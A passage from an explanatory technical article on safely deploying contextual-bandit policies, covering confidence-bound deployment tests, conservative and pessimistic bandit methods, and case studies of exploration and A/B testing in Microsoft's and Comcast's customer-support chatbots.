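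n = b²·ln(2/δ) / (2·ε²).

At 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, this is about 74,000 logged requests if weighted rewards lie between 0 and 2, and about 184 million if they lie between 0 and 100. The empirical Bernstein bound reduces the second figure to about 6 million in the video example, which is still a lot of traffic for one type of request.

### What the experiments found

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on classification and ranking. In classification, the policy picks a class and earns a reward if it is correct. The datasets were USPS (handwritten digits, 10 classes), 20 Newsgroups (20 classes) and RCV1 (news stories, 53 classes). In ranking, the policy orders documents for a search query and simulated users click on the results. The datasets were MSLR-WEB10K, Yahoo Webscope and Istella-s, with between 10,000 and about 36,000 queries each. The baseline had learned from only 1% of the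 classification labels or 0.1% of the ranking labels, which left room for improvement.

Some versions had very noisy feedback, such as a classification task where a right answer earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%.

The comparison included an offline method that learned only from the baseline's choices, and online methods that explored from the first request. The online methods for classification were ε-greedy (which picks a random action a fixed share of the time), Boltzmann exploration, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. For ranking, they were an online version of RankSVM and Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent. The researchers also tested SEA without confidence bounds, so that it switched policies as soon as the new one's estimated performance matched the current one's.

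The table gives some of the rewards gained or lost relative to the baseline during training. The online method is ε-greedy in the first two rows and RankSVM in the others.

| Setting | Rounds | Online method | SEA | SEA without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, perfect feedback | 1 million | 499,606 | 540,070 | 564,201 |
| RCV1, noisy feedback | 100,000 | −1,362 | 707 | 906 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, position-biased clicks | 10 million | 725,201 | 634,676 | 927,569 |
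| MSLR-WEB10K, near-random clicks | 10 million | 849,714 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Istella-s, near-random clicks | 10 million | −138,289 | 0 | 0 |

SEA never performed meaningfully worse than the baseline. It also learned better rankers than the offline method when clicks were reliable. On MSLR-WEB10K with perfect clicks, its final ranking quality was 0.43 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.35 for the offline method.

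In the last two rows, SEA avoided a large loss on Istella-s, where nearly 90% of the documents are irrelevant, but gave up almost all of a large gain on MSLR-WEB10K.

SEA without bounds was just as safe in these experiments and often earned more reward. But the classification experiments were a fairly easy test of safety, because the ε-greedy baseline kept every propensity well above zero. SEA without bounds also got stuck under near-random clicks, so the confidence bounds cannot be the only cause. Jagerman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that learning from logs works badly when feedback is very noisy.

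### Gaps in the proof

SEA is proven to avoid deploying a worse policy with a probability of at least 90% at any given time. This guarantee applies to each point in time separately, so the chance of avoiding every bad deployment over a year can be lower than 90%. Across ten independent tests, for example, the chance of at least one bad deployment could be as high as 65%.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, whereas SEA tests after every request. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, and in its experiments they are not much wider than ordinary intervals. A company that updates its router daily should probably use these bounds.

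SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same log, but the confidence bound assumes the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data, so the winner's curse can return. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits the log instead, and keeps the baseline wherever the evidence for a change is too weak. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, its error rate stayed at or below 5%.

The third problem is that SEA is stricter than necessary. With 10,000 logged requests and a satisfaction rate near 0.7, each policy's range extends at least 0.013 either side of its estimate, so the new policy's estimate has to be about 0.027 higher. A policy that changes the action for only 2% of requests can improve the average by at most 0.02, so it has almost no chance of passing.

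The remedy is to put a lower bound on the difference in performance between the two policies, because requests that both handle identically then cancel out. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such a bound to decide how many answers a language model should generate before returning the best one, choosing more than one only if the bound on the improvement is positive.

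### A budget for exploration

SEA waits for evidence from whatever exploration the current policy happens to do. Conservative bandits explore deliberately but limit the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced the idea and named dialogue systems as one possible use. If v₀ is the baseline's average reward and vₛ is the average reward of the action chosen in round s, then at every round t

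v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ ≥ (1 − α) · v₀ · t.

With α = 0.05 and a baseline reward of 0.7 per round, the policy can lose up to 0.05 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 35 in total reward over 1,000 rounds. This allows 50 exploratory actions that yield no reward, since each loses 0.7 relative to the baseline. If video satisfied 60% of users, the same limit would allow 350 video requests, since each would lose only 0.1 on average.

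Video's satisfaction rate is unknown at the start, so the system has to assume the lowest possible rate. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound. It then calculates whether the budget would stay above zero if every uncertain action earned only its lower bound. If so, it takes the action, and otherwise it plays the baseline. In the example, 19 music requests build up enough budget for the first video request. As evidence about video accumulates, the lower bound rises and the system can explore faster.

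Wu and colleagues proved that Conservative UCB has much lower regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, than building up a large budget first and exploring freely afterwards. Building up the budget first multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB only adds a term proportional to 1/(α·v₀), so halving α roughly doubles the added regret. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In simulations with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's long-run average regret was nearly as low as that of the unconstrained algorithm.

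*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended this to decisions that depend on context. It assumes that an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights, and explores only if it would stay within the budget even under the worst weights in that set. The total reward lost to this caution stays constant however long the system runs. But Jagerman and colleagues could not run this method on their datasets, because it solves a constrained optimisation problem before every action.

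The limit's effect also depends on when it is checked. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a version that checks the budget only at set checkpoints, so the budget can go negative between them. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit to each round separately. In the music example, every action would need an expected reward of at least 0.665, which rules out video at 0.6 however much budget the router has saved.

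*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies systems that show users two options and learn which they prefer. The paper scores each pair by its better option, so a system can always test a new option beside a trusted one. A support bot could do this with two help articles, but a voice assistant usually has to act on one interpretation.

### Protecting a second metric

A policy can increase a single reward while worsening something else that users need. Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied this problem at Facebook in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, where a policy chose the upload quality for each video. Higher-quality uploads are desirable but take longer and fail more often. They maximised a reward for quality while requiring the probability of a successful upload to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's.

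The method draws one model at random from those that are plausible given the data (Thompson sampling). It uses that model to discard every action that would break the limit, then picks the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. The limit applies to each upload. A limit on the total could let the policy make high-quality uploads less reliable as long as other uploads compensated.

Daulton and colleagues measured this danger in 1,000 simulated problems with 100 actions each. A conservative bandit with a cumulative limit learned policies that broke the limit on individual decisions more than 40% of the time at larger values of α. When the same algorithm's limit applied to each decision, there were no violations, but the policy hardly moved from the baseline. Their own method earned more reward and broke the limit only occasionally, because of its random draws.

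They then used A/B tests on live uploads to tune α and the rewards for each quality level. Every policy without the limit reduced reliability, while many policies with it improved both quality and reliability. This is strong evidence that the limit helps, although finding good settings required live tests. A voice assistant could use the same design to raise satisfaction without reducing completed purchases.

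### Learning with a lower bound

Pessimistic learning applies caution during training as well as at deployment. It searches for the policy with the highest lower bound on reward, so a high estimate based on a few lucky requests does little to raise a policy's ranking.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, do this by shrinking large weighted rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, their estimate is

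V̂_LS(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ·wᵢ·rᵢ).

A small λ gives almost the ordinary IPS estimate, and a larger one shrinks the estimate more. Unlike clipping, the formula has no hard ceiling. Sakhi and colleagues used λ = 1/√n in their evaluation experiments, which is about 0.032 for 1,000 requests. At that value, a satisfied user with a weight of 1 counts as 0.98, and one with a weight of 100 counts as 45.

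In the misleading log, the estimate for "always video" falls from 0.80 to 0.36, while "always music" stays at about 0.69. Subtracting ln(1/δ)/(λ·n), about 0.09 here, gives a 95% lower bound of 0.27 for video, which is far more informative than SEA's −0.83. The subtraction is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest smoothed estimate also has the highest lower bound. But even if video truly satisfied 80% of users, this rule would typically keep choosing music until the log held about 110,000 requests.

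Sakhi and colleagues also tested policy selection with a faulty logging policy and candidates that included policies trained on its noisy logs. Across 110 scenarios, selecting by IPS or self-normalised estimates sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging one. Pessimistic selection never did, and logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalisation. These results are better evidence for confidence bounds than the SEA experiments, where plain estimates caused no harm.

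Training searches over infinitely many policies, so it needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Sakhi and colleagues use a PAC-Bayesian bound, which subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from a reference, usually the logging policy. On average across 200 scenarios, the bound guaranteed 26% of the largest possible improvement, and the learned policies achieved 37%.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) addresses catalogues that gain new items. Its method maximises estimated reward while keeping a lower bound on the policy's value above a safety threshold.

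*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) adapted the method to systems that repeatedly retrain on all their past logs and redeploy. Its experiments kept the total number of interactions fixed and varied the number of updates. On CIFAR100, a set of images in 100 classes, average reward rose from 0.21 with one update to 0.46 with ten and 0.56 with a hundred. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it rose from 0.68 with one update to 0.79 with ten, close to the maximum of 0.80, and then stopped improving. These gains are probably larger than they would be for a live assistant, because the experiments started from a policy that chose at random.

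Pessimism does not always produce the best policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compared a simpler training objective with four pessimistic methods, including logarithmic smoothing, and none of the four beat it at any strength of pessimism. The paper argues that pessimism addresses statistical uncertainty but does not make a difficult objective easier to optimise. This limitation matters less for a router with five or six candidates per request than for a system that chooses among thousands of items.

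### Where the guarantees fail

The deployment tests assume that future traffic will resemble the log. If a new film has the same name as an album and people start using the name to mean the film, a bound that was valid for last month's requests can be wrong today. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write inventory policies, adds an explicit allowance for the mismatch between replayed data and deployment. A router could do the same, though someone would have to choose the size of the allowance. If they judged that shifting traffic might reduce the improvement by 0.02, the lower bound on the improvement would have to exceed 0.02. Haddouche and Sakhi have a bound that allows the contexts to change over time, but they leave open whether their algorithm still converges on the best policy in that case.

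Wrong propensities are worse, because more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The earlier bug halved video's recorded propensity and pushed its average IPS estimate to 1.2. With that bug, SEA would typically switch to video after about 6,800 requests, and satisfaction would fall from about 0.70 to 0.60. An engineer could detect this bug from the average importance weight, which would be about 2 instead of 1.

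The reward must also measure what users care about. Suppose the satisfaction model catches 60% of failures for music but only 30% for video. Music's true satisfaction of 0.70 then appears as 0.82, and video's 0.60 appears as 0.88. With enough data, every test described here would favour video. If the model missed the same share of failures for both, music would still score higher.

Even with stable traffic, correct propensities and a perfect reward, a policy can raise the average while harming a small group of requests. Suppose a new policy raises satisfaction from 0.70 to 0.72 on 98% of requests and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.40 on the other 2%. The average rises by about 0.01, so the policy can pass even though it now fails on most of that 2%.

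*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) puts lower bounds on measures of the whole reward distribution instead of just its average. These measures are useful when rewards have many possible values, but the average of a yes-or-no reward already determines its whole distribution, so they don't reveal the harmed group.

A company can test each group separately, but a group with 2% of the traffic needs a log about fifty times as large for the same precision. If it tests many groups, it must also correct for the higher chance of a false result. Kachuee and Lee instead limit how much the router's behaviour may change in each domain, which protects small domains without first needing precise estimates of their rewards.

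## Microsoft's support bot

Microsoft released new policies for its support bot without proving that each was at least as good as the last. Its engineers relied on cautious exploration, estimates from logged data and live tests. The bot, the Microsoft Virtual Agent, gives customers a first answer about products such as Windows, Office and Xbox. Karampatziakis and colleagues described the early design and its mistakes in 2019. Sajeev and colleagues reported A/B test results in 2021, including one for a policy that passed its test and later made the bot worse.

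### Two decisions

One bandit chooses a response when a customer types a problem, such as "i lost my email". A search step finds a short list of possible solutions. The policy can then open one directly, ask a yes-or-no question to confirm what the customer means, offer two to four topics along with "None of the above", or reply that it did not understand. The policy's context includes the customer's words and operating system.

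The other bandit acts before the customer has typed anything. In Windows 10, each page of the Settings app has a "Get help" link that opens the bot with a list of up to six suggested topics. Editors had written these lists by hand, but most of the roughly 200 pages showed the same six topics. The bandit uses the page the customer came from to choose from about 3,000 topics, and it can fall back on the editors' list. There are more than 10²⁰ possible lists of six, so the system scores topics one at a time and ranks them.

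### Clicks, surveys and escalations

Clicks are the most plentiful feedback, but Microsoft did not optimise for them alone because the business did not care about them as a measure. They are also missing whenever the bot opens a solution without asking. The main reward came from the survey question "Did this solve your problem?", which customers could answer or skip. Microsoft's most important measure, the problem resolution rate, is the share of answered sessions in which the answer was positive.

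The last signal is escalation, when a customer asks for a human agent. Each escalation costs the call centre money. At first the team only monitored escalations. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier technical-support pilot that instead gave them a large negative reward.

Most customers skipped the survey, so in 2019 the team filled in the missing answers with a model's predictions. They fitted the model to sessions with answers, using clues such as whether the customer had clicked "None of the above". They advised against using escalation as a clue, even though it would predict the answers well, because it is probably a result of the bad experience the model is meant to predict. Training on the predicted rewards gave better results on held-out data than training on the survey answers alone.

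The predictions can still be wrong for customers who never answer. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to predict satisfaction from the transcripts of support sessions. The average prediction was 3.62 in the 537 sessions where the customer returned a survey and 2.91 in the 8,343 where they did not. A model fitted only to the first group would probably overestimate satisfaction in the second, unless its inputs accounted for the difference. The clarifying policies of 2021 were trained only on sessions with an actual "yes" or "no", not on predicted answers, so their training data left out customers who didn't answer.

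### Why epsilon-greedy exploration failed

The bot first explored with the epsilon-greedy method, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise following the current policy. This method is easy to add to a rule-based system because it needs no scores for the alternatives. But it tries absurd answers as often as plausible ones, and it explores just as much where the evidence is already strong.

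Karampatziakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 actions and ε = 0.1. The current policy's top-ranked action has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905, and each of the others has 0.1/20 = 0.005. A new policy might pick a single action for each request, matching the current policy's top-ranked action half the time. When the logged action is the one the new policy picks, the log entry has a weight of 1/0.905 ≈ 1.1 if that action is the top-ranked one and 1/0.005 = 200 if it isn't. All other entries have a weight of 0.

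The weights average 1, so over n requests they add up to about n. The average squared weight is

0.5 × 0.905 × (1/0.905)² + 0.5 × 0.005 × (1/0.005)² ≈ 0.55 + 100 ≈ 100.6.

The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that the log is worth, is therefore

n_eff ≈ n² / (100.6 × n) ≈ 0.01n.

A log of 100,000 requests has an effective sample size of about 1,000 for evaluating the new policy. The old and new policies disagree on 50,000 requests, but the bot tried the new policy's choice on only about 250 of those. These 250 requests carry half of the total weight in the estimate.

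The paper describes the new policy as acting randomly when it does not agree. The effective sample size of 0.01n is correct if "randomly" means the policy picks one arbitrary action for each of those requests. If it instead spread its probability evenly over all 20 actions, the effective sample size would be about 0.19n.

Epsilon-greedy exploration can work well when a system has more data and safer actions to choose from. Agarwal and colleagues used it on the MSN homepage with ε at 33%, and clicks on one part of the page rose by more than 25% in a two-week test. MSN handled thousands of requests per second, and editors had selected every article the system could show. The support bot had far fewer rewards to learn from, and a random answer could send a customer to the wrong repair.

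### Exploring among plausible answers

The team could have capped the largest weights, but they considered this a temporary fix because it adds bias. They wanted the bot to explore better actions in the first place. This was difficult because the current policy, a mixture of rules and models, returned only one answer. The search methods scored the alternatives, but on scales that the team could not compare.

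They therefore used ranks. They always put the rules' choice first and ordered the other candidates by a rough transformation of the scores. Each rank had a hand-set weight, and an action's propensity was its rank's weight divided by the total weight of the available actions.

Suppose the top-ranked action keeps its propensity of 0.905, the second-ranked action gets 0.04, the third gets 0.02 and the other 17 share the remaining 0.035. The bot still picks the top-ranked action exactly as often as before, but a new policy that picks the second-ranked action on half of all requests now has an effective sample size of about 0.077n, nearly eight times as large. However, actions near the bottom of the ranking become even harder to evaluate.

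On real data, the rank-based system produced much more robust estimates than the epsilon-greedy one. The estimates came from different production systems, so the exploration method may not explain the whole difference. The same idea had already worked in web search. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) reasoned in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* that an improvement on a good policy probably resembles it, so exploring close to current behaviour is safer and more informative.

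### Staying close to the logging policy

Another remedy changes the training. Instead of simply maximising the estimated reward V̂(π), the team rewarded each new policy for staying close to the logging policy μ. A common form of this, called regularisation, maximises

V̂(π) − c · KL(π‖μ), where KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|x) · ln[π(a|x)/μ(a|x)], averaged over contexts.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that regularisation could raise the effective sample size fivefold, which makes confidence intervals about 2.2 times narrower, without much effect on the average reward.

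In the 20-action example, raising the agreement between the policies from 50% to 90% would have almost this effect, increasing n_eff from 0.01n to 0.048n. The new policy could then change only a tenth of the bot's top-ranked answers in one update. Regularisation also makes an automatically updating policy more stable, because each version must resemble the previous one.

The team found that KL(μ‖π), which swaps the two policies, worked about as well. The choice matters more if the logging policy never takes some actions. KL(π‖μ) is then infinite for any policy that might take one of those actions, so it rules them out completely. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that KL(μ‖π) stays finite. Training with it can therefore still favour an action that the logging policy never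 took.

They also proved that regularisation can reduce the data needed. With a strong enough penalty, halving the error takes about twice as much data, compared with four times as much without one. This advantage disappears when the penalty is weak. The error is the shortfall measured on reward minus penalty, not on reward alone, so the theorem does not guarantee faster progress towards the policy customers would like best.

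### Rules around the learner

In the bot's original design, hand-written rules could bypass the learned policy, restrict its options or override its choice. Overriding harmed learning the most, because the log then paired one action with the propensity of another. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this on MSN data by overriding 10% of the logged choices. Training and test estimates of a policy's performance then differed by a factor of three, compared with at most 5% on correct data.

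Microsoft rebuilt the bot so that the policy handled every request but could choose only among actions that the business rules allowed. One of the most important rules was that a customer who asks for a human must get one. Other rules became starting assumptions that the policy could unlearn. For example, the old bot chose step-by-step troubleshooting dialogues over articles. That is usually sensible, but it doesn't help with an uncommon problem that only an article covers.

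The rules change regularly, and the log can help the team check a change before making it. The bot recorded both the allowed actions and the wider set that the search step had found. If a new rule removes some actions, the team can estimate the effect from past rewards. If it allows new ones, the log has no rewards for them, so people have to label examples to judge the risk.

The team also suggested capping the probability of newly allowed actions. The bot runs the model's training rules alongside the new rules and limits the probability of any action that only the new rules allow. With a 2% cap, for example, an untested article would reach at most about 200 of the next 10,000 customers. This provides the data the next model needs to evaluate the article, after which the cap can be removed.

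### A broken random seed

Random exploration conflicts with customers' expectation that the same question will get the same answer. The team therefore set the random number generator's seed from the customer's ID and the question. A customer who repeats a question gets the same draw, while other customers get different ones.

At one point, the ID began to arrive empty for a large share of the traffic, and the offline estimates stopped matching the online results. Without the ID, the seed depends only on the question, so every customer who types the same words gets the same draw. If the log records a propensity of 0.1 for an article, one in ten of those customers should see it, but instead either all of them do or none do.

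Microsoft then added statistical tests like those in the search-engine study by Li and colleagues. One test compares how often an action appears in the log with its expected frequency given the propensities. Another gives each request a score of 1/p if the bot chose the action and 1/(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the action's propensity. If the randomisation is correct, the average score should be 2. With p = 0.1, for example, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 2. If everyone who asked the question saw the article, the average for that question would be 10, and if nobody did, it would be 1.11.

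But the tests could miss this fault if the team pooled many different questions. About a tenth of the questions would get the article, so the overall average could still be close to 2. Testing common questions separately would be more likely to reveal it.

### Thompson sampling and neural-linear bandits

By 2021, the bot explored more where it had less evidence. For the suggested topics it used Thompson sampling, which keeps a distribution of plausible success rates for each action, draws one value from each distribution and gives priority to the action with the highest draw. For an action with s successes and f failures, Microsoft used Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which narrows as the counts grow.

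Suppose topic A has solved the problem for 60 of 100 customers, topic B for 3 of 6, and topic C for 300 of 600. B and C have the same success rate, but B's draw beats A's about 30% of the time, and C's only about 3%. The bot therefore keeps testing B, which might turn out to be better than A, and rarely tries C.

For each topic on a settings page, the bot kept separate counts of clicks and survey answers. It scored the topic by combining a random draw based on the clicks with one based on the survey answers. It also scored the option of ignoring the list and typing a question, and ended the list where that option ranked. The system updated the counts every four hours from a moving window of recent data. A daily job looked for new topics to add among articles that had already helped customers who typed a question from the same page.

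As a safeguard, the bot added up the sampled scores in its own list and in the editors' list, then showed the list with the higher total. This protects less well than a confidence bound, because a high random draw raises a list's total. If both totals use the same draws, the editors' list can have the higher total only when the bot's list is shorter or when an earlier filtering step has dropped some of the editors' topics.

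Separate counts are useless for typed questions because few customers use exactly the same words. For these, the team used a neural-linear bandit. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared ways to combine neural networks with Thompson sampling and found this method robust and easy to tune. A neural network first learns to predict the reward from the question, the candidate answer and the context. The engineers then remove its last layer and use the output of the layer below as features φ(x,a). Microsoft's bot had 2,048 of these features. A linear regression then predicts the reward from them.

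The advantage of the regression is that its uncertainty has a simple formula. If B is the sum of φφᵀ over the training data, then

b(a) = 1 / (φ(x,a)ᵀ B⁻¹ φ(x,a))

is roughly the number of times the bot has tried similar answers to similar questions. If every pair of question and answer had its own feature, b(a) would be exactly that count.

Microsoft paired this with a sampling rule called EwS. The bot chooses each answer with a probability proportional to exp(−2 · b(a) · g(a)²), where g(a) is the gap between the answer's predicted reward and the best one. If two alternatives are both 0.2 below the best, but one has a b(a) of 10 and the other 100, the bot chooses the first about 31% of the time and the second about 0.02%.

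This rule gives the propensity of each draw directly. With Thompson sampling, which has no formula for propensities, the team would have to estimate them by simulating many draws. *Minimum Empirical Divergence for Sub-Gaussian Linear Bandits* (Balagopalan, 2024) has since proposed another method with the same advantage.

The main weakness is assuming that all the uncertainty lies in the last layer. If the network has not learned to distinguish a new error message from a familiar one, b(a) will be high for an answer that nobody with the new error has tried. Sajeev and colleagues acknowledge that the related assumption, that rewards are linear in the features, is hard to check in practice.

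### Results for clarifying questions

Before a live test, each clarifying policy had to beat the logging policy on a self-normalised estimate with low variance. The table shows three of the A/B tests that followed. All changes are relative, so a 12.45% gain would raise a 50% resolution rate to about 56%. Self-help success means the bot gave an answer and the customer neither escalated nor called it unhelpful. Engagement means the customer sent at least one message after the greeting. The p-value and sample size are in brackets.

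| Measure | First neural-linear policy | Escalation added to the reward | Hourly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem resolution | +12.45% (p < 10⁻¹⁰; 94,000) | +4.66% (p < 10⁻¹⁰; 42,000) | +1.48% (p = 0.031; 90,000) |
| Escalation | −1.12% (p = 0.060; 473,000) | −2.29% (p = 0.016; 263,000) | −0.5% (p = 0.44; 590,000) |
| Self-help success | +0.49% (p = 0.030; 473,000) | −1.72% (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷; 263,000) | −0.0014% (p = 0.15; 590,000) |
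| Engagement | +0.07% (p = 0.54; 632,000) | −0.01% (p = 0.93; 363,000) | +0.13% (p = 0.19; 795,000) |

(The −0.0014% is probably a misprint, because so small a change would have a p-value close to 1 at this sample size.)

The 12.45% gain over an earlier neural network is impressive and very unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test against the original rules, the neural-linear policy resolved more problems according to the survey but had a worse escalation rate. Sajeev and colleagues think this is because the policy more often decided that no candidate matched the request, so customers got no answer and asked for a human.

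That behaviour could also inflate the resolution rate. Suppose 1,000 customers answer the survey and 500 say "yes". If a more cautious bot had given no answer to 100 of them, including ten who said "yes", those 100 would never have seen the survey. The resolution rate would have been 490/900, or about 54%, instead of 50%, even though the bot would have solved ten fewer problems. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) shows that optional surveys can bias an A/B test in this way even if the company assigns users at random, because the treatment can affect who responds.

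This probably does not explain most of the 12.45%, since escalations did not rise in that test. But self-help success rose by only 0.49%, which suggests that the benefit across all customers was smaller than the survey figure implies. (Self-help success is a blunt measure too, because it counts customers who silently give up after an answer as successes.)

### The policy that passed its test

The first bandit for suggested topics scored each topic by multiplying a sampled probability of a click by a sampled probability of a "yes" in the survey after a click. It updated automatically. In an A/B test against the editors' lists, it improved self-help success and engagement, so Microsoft deployed it to all production traffic. Sajeev and colleagues do not report the effect on problem resolution in that test.

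After the launch, the team kept a small experiment running in which a few customers still got the editors' lists. Over time, this comparison showed that the new policy was lowering the problem resolution rate and that its gains in the other two measures were shrinking. The paper does not give a figure for how much the resolution rate fell. The team decided that the remaining gains did not justify a drop in its main measure, and called the decision to keep monitoring crucial.

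Without the small control group, the decline would have been hard to see. The resolution rate also changes when Microsoft releases an update or customers start having different problems, so a fall over time would not have shown that the bandit was the cause. The automated monitoring looked for unusual behaviour, so a slow decline might never trigger an alert.

The paper does not establish the cause, but one plausible cause is that the score ignored what happens to customers who do not click. Suppose 30% of customers click topic A, which solves the problem for 40% of them, while 15% click topic B, which solves it for 70%. A's score is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and B's is 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, so A ranks higher. But if the customers who don't click type a question instead, and half of them get a solution, then out of 200 customers, showing A would solve 24 + 70 = 94 problems and showing B would solve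 21 + 85 = 106.

The team replaced the product with a weighted score:

log Q = λ · log Q_click + (1 − λ) · log Q_survey.

Each settings page had its own λ, which gave clicks less weight once the page had enough survey answers. The ranking is the same as before at λ = 0.5, but topic B ranks above topic A at λ = 0.2. The next table shows the A/B test of the new policy and the monitoring experiment that continued for several weeks after Microsoft deployed it.

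| Measure | A/B test before deployment | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Problem resolution | +1.13% (p = 0.24; 36,000) | +2.36% (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵; 104,000) |
| Escalation | −1.73% (p = 0.37; 193,000) | −4.09% (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶; 549,000) |
| Self-help success | +2.93% (p < 10⁻¹⁰; 193,000) | +4.70% (p < 10⁻¹⁰; 549,000) |
| Engagement | +2.13% (p < 10⁻¹⁰; 272,000) | +4.54% (p < 10⁻¹⁰; 766,000) |

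This time, every measure improved after deployment. The increase in the resolution gain from 1.13% to 2.36% could be due to chance, but the later result is strong evidence that the policy was better than the control.

Such reversals seem to be unusual for ordinary product changes. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) consulted experts from 15 online platforms, who largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between a short test and the long run. But Sigerson and colleagues also note that a contextual bandit keeps changing as it trains on new data, even if nobody edits it. A test of an updating policy therefore covers only the versions that ran during the test.

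An A/B test can mislead if both policies learn from the same data. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that a policy that explores too little can look better than it is, because it learns from the other policy's exploration without giving up reward to explore. The test can then favour the worse policy. Karampatziakis and colleagues had already advised training an updating policy only on its own share of the traffic during a test, and the hourly neural-linear policy was trained this way. The drawback is that each policy learns from less data.

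### Did exploration harm customers?

Karampatziakis and colleagues reassure engineers that, in their experience, the effect of safe and controlled exploration was indistinguishable from statistical fluctuations. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large a loss they could have detected.

The 2021 results suggest that modest losses would have been easy to miss. In the A/B test of the revised topic policy, problem resolution rose by 1.13% with a p-value of 0.24. Even with 36,000 survey answers, this implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75% to +3.0%, which includes a fall of half a percent.

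A better check is a non-inferiority test, in which the company chooses the largest loss it would accept and requires evidence that the true loss is smaller. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends using one for every guard-rail metric, alongside the usual test for harm. At this confidence level, the revised policy would pass if Microsoft accepted a loss of up to 1% in problem resolution, but would fail if it accepted only 0.5%.

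The hourly neural-linear policy offers some support for the claim. It explored more than the fixed policy it replaced, yet problem resolution rose by 1.48%. But it also retrained on new data every hour, and the gains from retraining could have outweighed any harm from the exploration.

*PIE* (2023) measured the harm and benefit of exploration separately on Facebook Watch, a video service. One group of users saw exploratory videos, but their recommendation model learned nothing from the results, which isolated the harm. Another group saw no exploratory videos, but their model learned from other people's exploration, which isolated the benefit. With both effects combined, four weeks of testing found no significant change in viewing or retention. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or negative effects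 on engagement.

Microsoft's claim is therefore plausible when the system explores among answers that already look reasonable, as in the rank-based system. It does not extend to epsilon-greedy exploration, which the team abandoned, or to the slower harm from a badly chosen reward, which appeared only after the first topic policy had passed its test.

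## Comcast's support assistant

Engineers at Comcast published figures for the harm from exploration, which Microsoft's team did not. *Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit in the Xfinity Assistant, which supports Comcast's internet and television customers. The bandit had only three actions, but it had very little data.

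When a customer opens the assistant, it can show a card offering to troubleshoot the internet connection, one for the television, or no card. The context is mostly technical data from the customer's equipment, including about 750 kinds of message from the internet gateway and about 80 measures of Wi-Fi quality. Television errors are rarer, so the television card appeared much less often.

Comcast wanted to reduce the abandonment rate, the share of customers who leave before clicking a card or typing a question. It also tracked the click-through rate (clicks per card shown) and the share of sessions in which a card was shown. Neither is enough alone, because a bot could get a high click-through rate by showing cards only to the few customers with obvious faults.

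The project began with 30,000 data points a month, which grew to about 200,000 within a year and more than a million after two years. By comparison, search engines and news sites can collect millions a day.

### Four ways to collect data

The team first logged its deterministic production policy, which always showed the action the model ranked highest. The estimates from these logs were poor, so the team tried an epsilon-greedy version, which chose at random 5% of the time. When that also failed, the team built two policies to collect data. One chose uniformly at random, with a probability of one third for each action. The other, called the simplified exploration policy in the paper, set different probabilities for different customer segments.

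To build the segments, the team used the assistant's language system to label each customer's first message in past sessions as internet trouble, television trouble or something else. They then trained three yes-or-no models to predict these labels from the equipment data. One used gateway messages, another Wi-Fi measures and the third television errors. The three predictions together determined each customer's segment, and the engineers set the probabilities of the three actions for each segment by hand. A customer whose gateway was reporting faults could therefore have a high chance of seeing the internet card and a small chance of seeing something else.

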